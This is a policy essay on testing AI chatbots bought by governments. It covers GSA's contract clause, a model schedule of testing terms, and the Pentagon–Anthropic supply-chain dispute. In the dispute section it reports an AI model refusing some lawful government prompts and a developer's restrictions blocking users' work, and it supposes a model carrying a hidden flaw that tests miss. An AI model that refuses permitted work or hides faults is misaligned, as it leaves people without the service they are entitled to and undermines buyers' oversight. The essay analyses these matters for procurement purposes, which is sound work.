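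**Time to repair.** The June draft required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, which means ending the contract because the vendor had broken it. This protects a vendor from losing its contract over one grader's mistake. It also limits how secret the tests can be, because a vendor has to know what failed in order to fix it. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the draft required the government to disclose enough for the vendor to do so. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the government had to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited them as grounds for action against the vendor.

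This is a sensible compromise for a state to copy. The agency can show the integrator the conversations that went wrong and keep the rest of its test questions secret. The agency then needs new questions for the retest, because the integrator may have fixed only the answers it saw.

The contract should also limit the number of retests. Suppose the chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000, and the agency requires 3,000 clean conversations. The chatbot has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the integrator submits it five times without improving it, the chance that it passes at least once is more than 20%.

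**Suspension.** An agency needs the power to switch off a faulty chatbot so that it doesn't keep misleading claimants while its maker repairs it. GSA's March and June wording tied suspension to performance problems. The October wording lets the government suspend use "at any time", without setting any conditions. This avoids disputes over whether a problem is serious enough, but it also allows an official to suspend a product for a poor reason, such as disliking the company.

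The power to suspend matters less than it might appear, because a customer can usually stop using a product whenever it likes. But the agency may not have the right to stop paying, and the March text didn't mention payment during a suspension. An integrator that still receives its full monthly fee has little reason to fix the problem quickly. A state contract should stop the fee for any part of the service the agency has switched off.

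Ending the contract is expensive for the agency, which has to remove the chatbot, move its data and find a replacement. The March draft made the vendor pay reasonable removal costs only if the agency terminated because the vendor broke the "unbiased AI principles" on truthfulness and political neutrality. Under the October clause, as Will reports, if the agency terminates an order (a single purchase under a larger contract) for cause, the vendor owes removal costs of at most 25% of that order's value.

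The cap limits the vendor's payment to a quarter of the order's price. On a $1 million order, the vendor would pay at most $250,000, so if removal cost $400,000, the agency would pay the remaining $150,000. The cap suits a small integrator, which might otherwise owe more than it had earned, but it works badly for products sold at very low prices. xAI charges each federal agency $0.42 for Grok, so it would pay at most about ten cents, while retraining the staff who relied on Grok could cost thousands of dollars. A fixed sum written into the contract would avoid this problem.

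At the end of a contract, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data, including backups and any model weights it has fine-tuned for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The agency should copy its test records and conversation logs before then, because a claimant whom the chatbot misled may appeal after the contract has ended, and real conversations are the best material for testing the next chatbot. The March draft required vendors to let agencies export conversation histories in a standard format.

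### Binding the developer

If the integrator's contract with the developer doesn't repeat the testing terms, the integrator may have promised things it can't deliver. The March version of GSA's clause made the vendor responsible for ensuring that any company whose AI it used followed the clause. In June, GSA wanted the terms to pass down the whole supply chain according to each company's role. Since October, they have applied to subcontractors that both handle government data and help design, develop, deploy, run or monitor the model.

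Nvidia, the chip company, had asked for something like this. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote in a comment that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia was concerned with developers that publish their models and never see what customers do with them.

The rule also suits testing better than one might expect. If the developer runs the benefits chatbot's model on its own servers, the agency needs the developer's cooperation, and the terms reach the developer because it handles claimants' conversations. If the integrator has downloaded a published model and runs it itself, the developer handles no data and falls outside the rule, but the integrator can give testers access without asking anyone, as far as the model's licence allows. The case is harder when a cloud company hosts the model under a licence from the developer, because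 the cloud company handles the data while the developer may still decide which version is available and when it is retired.

A vendor's evidence of compliance consists of its subcontract terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. A signed statement that the developer permits testing does not prove that it does, but an agency could check in an afternoon by asking for a login and sending a few hundred messages of the kind that normally get an account suspended.

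### What vendors and civil liberties groups said

GSA invited comments on both drafts. In March it told companies that it would consider their comments but not formally respond. The June draft received more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

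Trade associations had more specific complaints. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected to evaluation methods that the government could keep secret and to liability for removal costs, and expressed particular concern about small firms. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions. But it said the duty to pass terms down to developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) was unworkable, and asked GSA to phase in the clause.

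The October clause partly addresses these complaints. It sets a fixed cap on removal costs, which meets part of ACT's objection, and it no longer counts a developer that only publishes its weights and handles no government data as a subcontractor. Vendors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to makers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but this exemption doesn't cover developers that publish only their weights.

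ACT is right that a vendor should know how the government will judge its product, but the vendor doesn't need to see the test questions for that. An agency could publish its topics, its definition of a serious failure and its marking rules, and keep only the questions and the answer key secret, much as students can know the syllabus and the pass mark without seeing the exam.

Civil liberties groups were concerned about what the tests would look for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and two other groups criticised the neutrality principles in the June draft. GSA then removed the list of principles and its ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that several people who had commented on the earlier drafts were relieved. The title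 quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the principles were. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries called the final text a significant improvement.

Under GSA's terms, vendors must still provide documents about the neutrality principles if asked, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the phrase means, and fears that officials could use it to exclude companies whose products they dislike. Anex-Ries sees the same risk, to a lesser degree, in the new wording on accuracy and objectivity.

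The wider power to suspend makes their concern more serious, because an official could design a test around a vague standard, keep the questions secret and suspend the product without giving a reason. The best protection is to define each failure narrowly, and "ideological" is too vague for that.

GSA's spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and that the revised clause reflected this. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thinks several parts of the clause could discourage companies from selling to the government. GSA is accepting feedback through its website and will hold another round of public comment during the formal rulemaking, but it has not set a date for that round.

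The March draft barred an AI system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped the ban in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), so anyone who copies the March draft in full would still include it. For a benefits chatbot, the ban could have conflicted with the test. If the integrator's policy was never to discuss another person's address, the chatbot might have broken the contract by giving a refusal that the agency's answer key marked as correct.

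### European and Australian model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. They differ from GSA's clause mainly in who does the testing. The full version follows the AI Act in requiring the supplier to manage risks, test the system and document the results, and it gives the buyer a right to audit whether the supplier has done so. Under GSA's clause, the buyer runs its own questions through the product. The European approach takes an agency less effort and produces more paperwork about how the supplier built the system, while the American one is more likely to reveal a wrong answer that the supplier never looked for.

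The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This trigger is closer to what a buyer needs than GSA's seven-day rule, because it doesn't depend on the vendor having noticed any harm. The European clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so an agency that attached them and wrote nothing else could have no agreed remedy even for a failure it had documented well.

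Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for AI that officials select and adapt for each purchase. Because the clauses are optional, they protect a purchase only if an official thinks to include them. The clauses also cover sellers that use AI to deliver a service, whereas GSA's October clause normally excludes a contractor's internal tools. A state could use the same wider scope in a contract with a call-centre company whose staff use a chatbot to answer claimants.

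### Terms for the benefits chatbot

A state agency could attach a schedule like this one to its contract with the integrator. The numbers are suggestions for this chatbot.

1. **Right to test.** The agency may test the chatbot at any time during the contract, by hand or automatically, without warning.
2. **Testers.** Anyone the agency appoints in writing has the same rights as its staff. The integrator may object only to a tester that competes with it or the developer.
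3. **Access.** Testers may use the live chatbot and an identical test copy that can handle 3,000 conversations in two days. The integrator doesn't charge for this use.
4. **Permission.** These terms override any terms of service. The developer's written consent to testing is attached, and the testers' accounts are exempt from automatic suspension.
5. **Secrecy.** The integrator and the developer may not train on the agency's questions, or read them except to fix a fault. The agency keeps their confidential documents secret as far as the law allows.
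6. **Changes.** The integrator gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its reasoning effort or the filters, and makes the change only after a new test. It logs smaller corrections to its instructions, and the agency checks them with a short test. Urgent safety repairs can go live at once, with notice the same day.
7. **Pass mark.** The chatbot must complete 3,000 ordinary conversations and 300 with people in danger without a serious failure. An annex defines serious failures, with examples.
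8. **Repair.** After a failed test, the integrator has 14 days to fix the problem. The agency retests with new questions, at the integrator's expense, no more than twice.
9. **Suspension.** The agency may switch off all or part of the chatbot at any time. It stops paying for a part that has failed a test until that part passes.
10. **Ending the contract.** If the second retest fails, the agency may leave without penalty, and the integrator pays the cost of switching up to a fixed sum.
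11. **Suppliers.** The integrator puts terms 1 to 6 into its contract with the developer and with any company that hosts the model, and shows the agency the wording.
12. **Records.** The agency receives all test records and conversation logs before the integrator deletes its copies.

The sixth term will cause the most trouble when the developer retires the model, since neither the agency nor the integrator chooses the date and the notice can be short. According to Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days this autumn, telling them on September 30 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30.

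Suppose the benefits chatbot had used that model. An integrator that took the five business days GSA allows would have told the agency on October 7. If it then needed three weeks to adapt its instructions to the new model, the agency could have started testing on October 28. Two caseworkers marking full time would have finished on November 5. If the chatbot had failed, the integrator's 14 days for repairs would have ended on November 19. With Thanksgiving in between, the caseworkers would have finished marking the retest on December 1, a day after the old model stopped working.

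The contract therefore needs to specify what claimants get if the new version hasn't passed testing by the time the old one is withdrawn. The agency shouldn't have to accept an untested model in the meantime. The integrator could keep a second model, from another developer, tested and ready, although this would raise the price. A cheaper option is a reduced service that gives out office hours, forms and phone numbers from fixed text and sends every question about eligibility to a person. The agency would pay less while the reduced service lasted, but would need enough staff to take the calls.

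## Whether public buyers have the bargaining power and the legal right to insist

The schedule of contract terms is useless to the benefits agency if no integrator will sign it or if a court strikes it down. The case for insisting on a testing condition rests on four premises:

1. Vendors want the contract enough to accept testing.
2. The harm that testing prevents is worth the cost.
3. Enough suppliers remain after some have refused.
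4. The government may lawfully attach the condition.

Each is easier to defend for some buyers and some conditions than for others.

### How much vendors want the business

Public buyers may have little bargaining power because the leading developers hardly need the government's money. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, later passed $47 billion (Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). The agreement's maximum, $100 million a year, would be about 0.2% of that. The share was larger at signing because the company was smaller. The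 research firm Sacra reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The federal deals of 2025 gave agencies even less money to withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1, and Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents per agency. But a company that charges so little presumably wants something other than the fee, such as a million employees getting used to its product, and an agency can withhold that too.

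A national government also has influence over companies that sell to it. Anthropic told the California court that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, but the court treated the estimate as unrebutted. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. After a later ruling for the government, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

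Anthropic's work with the department is also direct evidence that a leading developer will accept testing. Before a new Claude model goes into the department's systems, the department and outside cloud companies run security tests and independent evaluations. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work. It accepted this testing, and 18 months of vetting to get a security clearance for its facilities, even though the department provided a small share of its revenue.

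Anthropic refused a contract term about how the department could use Claude. Google's 2018 decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, was also about use. These cases therefore don't suggest that developers would turn down a contract that required testing. However, few public buyers have insisted on testing, so developers have had few chances to refuse.

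A single city has much less influence. A $1 million contract is about 0.002% of $47 billion, and a developer of that size might not respond to the city at all. But the same contract is a tenth of annual sales for an integrator that sells $10 million a year, so the city can press the integrator for tests of the finished chatbot. It still has little chance of getting special access to the underlying model.

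Fifty agencies with $1 million each could form a buying consortium, offer a $50 million contract and negotiate one set of testing terms. The GovAI Coalition's members share a form but do not pool their budgets. A consortium gains bargaining power only if its members agree not to buy from a vendor that refuses the terms. Otherwise, the vendor can sell to the least demanding members and wait for the rest to give in.

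California's bargaining power with AI vendors depends on how much its agencies spend on AI, which is a tiny part of the state's economy. A vendor that turns down state contracts can still sell to every private company in California. Some commentators still expect a large state to succeed alone. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), Cat Casey, who advises law firms on AI, writes that vendors can't afford to walk away from the world's fourth-largest economy. Casey also expected the new standards to start restricting access on July 28, but the state doesn't appear to have adopted any.

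### What the tests cost, and who pays

FedRAMP, the US federal programme for authorising cloud services, is the closest established comparison. In January 2024, GAO reported that estimates of the cost of getting a service authorised ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The traditional process often took a year or more. If testing a chatbot cost that much, many small integrators would give up on public contracts.

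But FedRAMP covers the security of a whole cloud service, and a test of the benefits chatbot can be much narrower. The 110 hours of marking would cost $6,600 at $60 an hour. Computing is also fairly cheap. The 2025 paper on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, reports that 21,730 test runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. An ordinary chatbot conversation should cost less than an agent's run. Most of the money would pay specialists to write the questions, try to trick the chatbot and explain the results.

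Suppose an outside firm charges $50,000 for the full test, and the agency needs four tests a year because the chatbot keeps changing. The annual bill is $200,000, or about eight cents for each of the chatbot's 2.4 million conversations. Whether this is worth paying depends on how bad the chatbot would be without it:

| Failure rate without testing | Bad conversations prevented each year if testing halves the rate | Cost of preventing one |
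|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | $167 |
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 | $17 |

At the lower failure rate, it is a close call whether testing is worth the money. A month of food benefits averages a little under $200 a person, so testing would pay for itself if a typical bad conversation cost a claimant a month's benefit, but not if most bad conversations only led to a second phone call. At the higher failure rate, testing is easy to justify. The agency doesn't know which rate it faces until it has run at least one test, so it has good reason to pay for the first and then decide the schedule for the rest. People hiding from someone violent need separate tests in any case, because a mistake could harm them far more than losing a month's benefit would.

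A county whose chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a month would pay over $2 per conversation for one $50,000 test a year. It should share a test with other counties that use the same product and benefits manual.

The burden on small vendors depends mostly on who pays. A $50,000 test is 5% of a $1 million contract but half of a $100,000 one. If all five bidders for the benefits contract had to commission tests, the four unsuccessful bidders would each lose $50,000. A large company could absorb the loss, but a small one might not bid again.

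The agency can avoid this by scoring the bids first, then paying to test only the best two. That would cost $100,000 instead of $250,000, and no vendor would need to risk its own money. A publicly funded testing body could reduce the cost further by testing abilities that many buyers need and letting any integrator use the results. Taxpayers would then pay to check private companies' products, but they would probably pay anyway, since a vendor that has to fund a test can raise its price.

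### Whether enough suppliers remain

An agency that insists on testing needs another supplier to turn to. The Pentagon could be firm with Anthropic because a rival was ready to replace it. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, according to a news article in the court record.

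How quickly an agency can change supplier depends on how it uses the model. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, GSA immediately suspended the company's models on its shared USAi platform, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove them. An assistant that employees open in a browser is evidently easier to replace than a model built into other systems. The speed of the removals doesn't prove that they were harmless, because the court record doesn't establish whether anyone's work suffered.

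The benefits agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can replace Alder with Cedar just by changing the name on the contract. A year later, staff will have learned the product and the integrator will hold the conversation logs, so switching will be harder. An agency that leaves testing to a later negotiation is likely to get worse terms.

Refusal is a bigger worry with developers than with integrators. Hundreds of companies can assemble a chatbot, but only a few train the most capable models, and they might all refuse the same demand. The agency could then use a model with published weights, which a tester can examine without the developer's permission, but that model might make more mistakes. Claimants could be worse off with a weaker model, even a fully tested one, than with a strong model that was only partly tested, so an agency shouldn't exclude the strongest models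 by demanding access it doesn't need.

Before publishing the tender, the agency should ask likely bidders which terms they would refuse. If all of them object to giving testers an unfiltered interface, the agency can drop that demand and keep the right to test the finished chatbot. If only one objects, the agency can reasonably expect the others to bid.

### A state as customer and as regulator

American courts give a state more freedom when it spends its own money than when it regulates business. The Constitution normally limits a state's power to discriminate against or burden trade with other states, but under the market-participant doctrine, those limits don't apply when the state itself is buying or selling. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell cement from its state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage, because the state was acting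 as a seller.

The market-participant doctrine covers only the state's own transaction. Alaska once sold state timber on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that the state was using the sale to regulate what buyers did afterwards, in a market where it was not a participant. The doctrine would protect a state that required tests of the chatbot it was buying, but a requirement that the developer test every model it sold to anyone in the country would be much more like Alaska's condition.

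A state's purchasing rule can also be struck down if it conflicts with federal law. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) because the state was punishing conduct that Congress had already regulated, not trying to get better goods. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts public authority require a labour agreement on one construction project. The authority wanted the work finished without strikes, as a private owner might.

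The benefits agency can justify its testing condition as a private company would, because an insurer buying a customer-service chatbot would also want to know how often it was wrong. That justification is weaker for a rule that punishes a company for its conduct elsewhere. California's order asks officials for recommendations on barring contractors that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Depending on the details, such a ban could resemble Wisconsin's more than a product test does.

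Federal agencies face a different constraint because federal law has required them since 1994 to prefer commercial products. The purchasing rules limit extra contract terms, as far as practicable, to those that law requires or that fit customary commercial practice. A vendor could object that ordinary customers don't get to run secret tests whenever they like. But the rule allows exceptions, and as more private companies ask to evaluate a new model before it replaces the old one, it will become harder to call such a term unusual. States are not bound by this federal preference, though some have similar rules.

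### Conditions under European and world trade rules

In the European Union, purchasing conditions must relate to what the public body is buying and be proportionate to it. The Court of Justice applied the first requirement in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), where an Austrian public buyer tendering for electricity gave 45% of the marks for the ability to supply renewable electricity. The court accepted that a buyer could favour renewable electricity and give it that much weight. But this buyer had rewarded bidders for having more renewable electricity than it planned to purchase, so that part of the criterion was unrelated to the contract. The buyer had also asked for figures it could not check.

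A European agency that awards marks for "accuracy" without any way to verify the bidders' figures might treat an honest bidder unfairly. A test would solve that problem, but it has to relate to the contract. An agency buying a benefits chatbot can test whether it handles appeal deadlines, but it would struggle to justify marks for how safely the developer's unrelated image generator behaves.

Whether a testing requirement is proportionate depends on how the system will be used. Two weeks of adversarial testing would be hard to justify for a chatbot that gives office hours, but much easier to justify for one that answers people in danger. Demanding the model's weights to check whether it states an income limit correctly would probably go too far in either case, because a tester can check that through the chat window.

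The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement has similar rules for the purchases it covers, including larger contracts by 37 American states. Technical requirements must not create unnecessary obstacles to international trade, and conditions for bidding must be essential to ensuring that a supplier can do the job. A state that accepted only tests by firms with an office in its own capital would risk a challenge. It could avoid that risk by accepting equivalent testers, as European buyers must.

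### Federal pressure on state rules

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and tied some federal funding to states' compliance with his policy of minimal regulation. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that the federal government may be sceptical of California's planned vendor certifications. The law firm expects the most friction over "harmful bias". In his order, Trump criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

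An executive order can't cancel a state's contract terms by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a valid regulation made under one. The December order called for legislation to override state AI laws, but said the proposal should exempt lawful state rules on the state's own procurement and use of AI. On paper, then, a testing condition in a state contract is among the forms of state AI policy safest from federal override.

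Losing funding is the more practical threat. The federal government pays part of the cost of running food benefits, and a state might abandon a lawful procurement condition to avoid a fight over grants. Courts limit this pressure by requiring federal funding conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not so severe that a state has no real choice. But a lawsuit can take years, during which the agency still has to pass annual budgets.

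The agency can also reduce the conflict through the test's design. Testers could send the chatbot pairs of questions with the same facts but different names, or the same question in fluent and in broken English, and count the wrong answers for each group. Since the benefits manual determines the right answer, the test would not require the chatbot to say anything false. A chatbot that passed would meet both California's concern about discrimination and the federal government's concern about truthfulness. If the agency instead required the chatbot to tell equal shares of each group that they qualified, regardless of income, the federal objection would be fair.

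California's order also tells the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, state agencies may keep buying from the company. Casey points out that the federal government is using procurement to shut a vendor out while California uses it to bring the vendor back in. She also warns that vendors could face 50 different state standards. States could reduce this problem by sharing test methods, even where their pass marks differ.

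### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most extreme recent use of buying power in AI concerned how a model could be used and had little to do with a failed test. In autumn 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model wasn't reliable enough for such uses and also objected on principle.

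On February 27, 2026, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two federal statutes. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

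The government's case is that a military buyer needs to know a product will work when a commander uses it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its restrictions had already stopped government users from getting work done, as when a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Anthropic later said it had no objection, but the D.C. Circuit found in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the episode had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

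The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A buyer can reasonably worry about new restrictions, whatever it thinks of the existing ones. Even a critical analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

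The judges also discussed whether anyone could trust the model itself. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing can't remove this concern. A model with a hidden flaw that appears in one in 100,000 situations would pass 3,000 independent tests about 97% of the time. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the concern is a reason to test all of them harder or keep them out of the most dangerous tasks, not to single out one company.

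On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo written after the public announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it had no access to deployed models, and the government dropped this argument. On March 4, the day after the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

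The department's regular testing gave Judge Lin a way to check the government's vague claim of distrust. The government argued that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change. Lin replied that the department decides when to install each new model and tests it first, and that no one had offered evidence that those tests were inadequate.

Lin described the department as "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and didn't say that the government had to keep buying Claude. She distinguished between the government's power as a party to a contract and its power as a sovereign. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their speech, but courts must weigh that right against the government's needs as a customer. Lin found that the government had gone far beyond ending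 a contract by trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic and making a public example of it. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test for contracts.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. He also held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair chance to contest it, was enough.

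The disagreement stems partly from the wording of the statutes. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the D.C. Circuit case refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority read this to cover a company that openly restricts its product, whatever its motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the court as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

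The statutes explain only part of the disagreement, as the two courts also read the government's motives differently. Lin relied heavily on officials' public attacks on the company, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the failed negotiation and to the department's judgement on national security. They could both be partly right, since the department may have had a real concern about reliability and also wanted to punish a critic. In that case, the legal question is whether it would have acted the same way without the criticism.

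On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive. For now, both decisions stand.

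The September ruling could affect testing in ways the judges didn't discuss. CCIA worries that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor count as a security risk. If so, a federal agency might use the statute to threaten a developer that enforced its ban on red-teaming, which would be a powerful but bad way to get test access. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Buyers need vendors to say when a product isn't ready for a task, as Amodei did about autonomous weapons. A company that fears exclusion may keep such doubts to itself, and testers would then lose one of their best guides to what to test.

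*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) claims that this fight could not take the same shape in Europe. That is plausible for ordinary purchases, since EU law lists the grounds for excluding a company and usually lets the company show that it has corrected the problem. But the EU's separate directive on defence purchasing is less protective. It allows a buyer to exclude a company it finds too unreliable for national security, even on evidence from protected sources.

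### Telling a safety test from a political one

A buyer can abuse a testing condition without breaking off relations as publicly as Hegseth did. Suppose Cedar wins the benefits contract, and its chief executive then goes on television and criticises the governor's cuts to food benefits. Two weeks later, the chatbot fails a surprise test. Cedar suspects revenge, but the agency says it only wants accurate answers.

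A safety test measures what the product does to the people who use it, in the job the agency is buying it for, and applies the same standard to every bidder. A political test depends on what the company believes or has said, or on a standard so vague that an official can fail anyone. An official has little discretion in deciding whether a product "tells a claimant who qualifies that she doesn't", but a great deal in deciding whether it "shows hostility to the state's values". The subject of a test doesn't determine which kind it is. A test for racial bias can be fair, and an arithmetic test can be a pretext if the agency gives it only to companies it dislikes.

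By this standard, the Department of War could have written a legitimate test for its main concern. It could have announced how many refusals it would tolerate, then given every bidder's model the same 500 lawful military tasks and counted the refusals. Claude might have failed, in which case Anthropic would have lost the contract because its product didn't suit the customer, but it could have kept selling to everyone else. Some people would still object to the tasks, but a purchasing test can't resolve disagreements about military policy.

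If the published tender defines a serious failure and states the pass mark, anyone can see that Cedar faced the same standard before and after the television interview. If the agency tests one vendor more often than another, it should record why. A random schedule would be better still, because no official could time a test to follow an interview.

The agency should send Cedar the failed conversations and a written explanation of which rule each one broke. Transcripts are much easier to check than a claim that a company can't be trusted, and a reviewer could use them to see whether the answers were wrong and whether another vendor had passed with the same fault. The Pentagon's memo gave reasons, but Lin found little evidence for them and no account of which milder measures the department had considered.

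The agency should also let Cedar respond before ending the contract. If claimants are in danger, the agency may have to switch the chatbot off first, but that doesn't justify ending the contract the same day. The statute in the D.C. Circuit case makes a similar distinction by letting an agency delay notice only for an urgent national security interest.

Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider its supply chain risk designation, and the Pentagon upheld it in June. The company complained that it should have heard sooner (Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Cedar would need a reviewer from outside the agency, such as an administrative judge, with the power to order a second tester to run new questions from the same brief. The reviewer would have to act quickly. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's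 decision while the case continued, describing the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026)). An integrator with one big customer might not survive months of such harm, though a large developer can. In its brief to the court, ACT raised a related concern that the government's action could discourage small businesses from federal work.

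The contract's remedies are enough to deal with a failed test. The agency has no good reason to tell the state's other suppliers to stop dealing with Cedar. A ban on the whole company should require a separate procedure and separate evidence about the company, such as falsified test results.

These safeguards would slow the agency down and give a bad vendor more chances to argue, and they can't reveal what an official was privately thinking. But if Cedar's chatbot gave four claimants the wrong income limit, a second firm testing it with new questions would probably find the same fault, regardless of what the chief executive had said on television.
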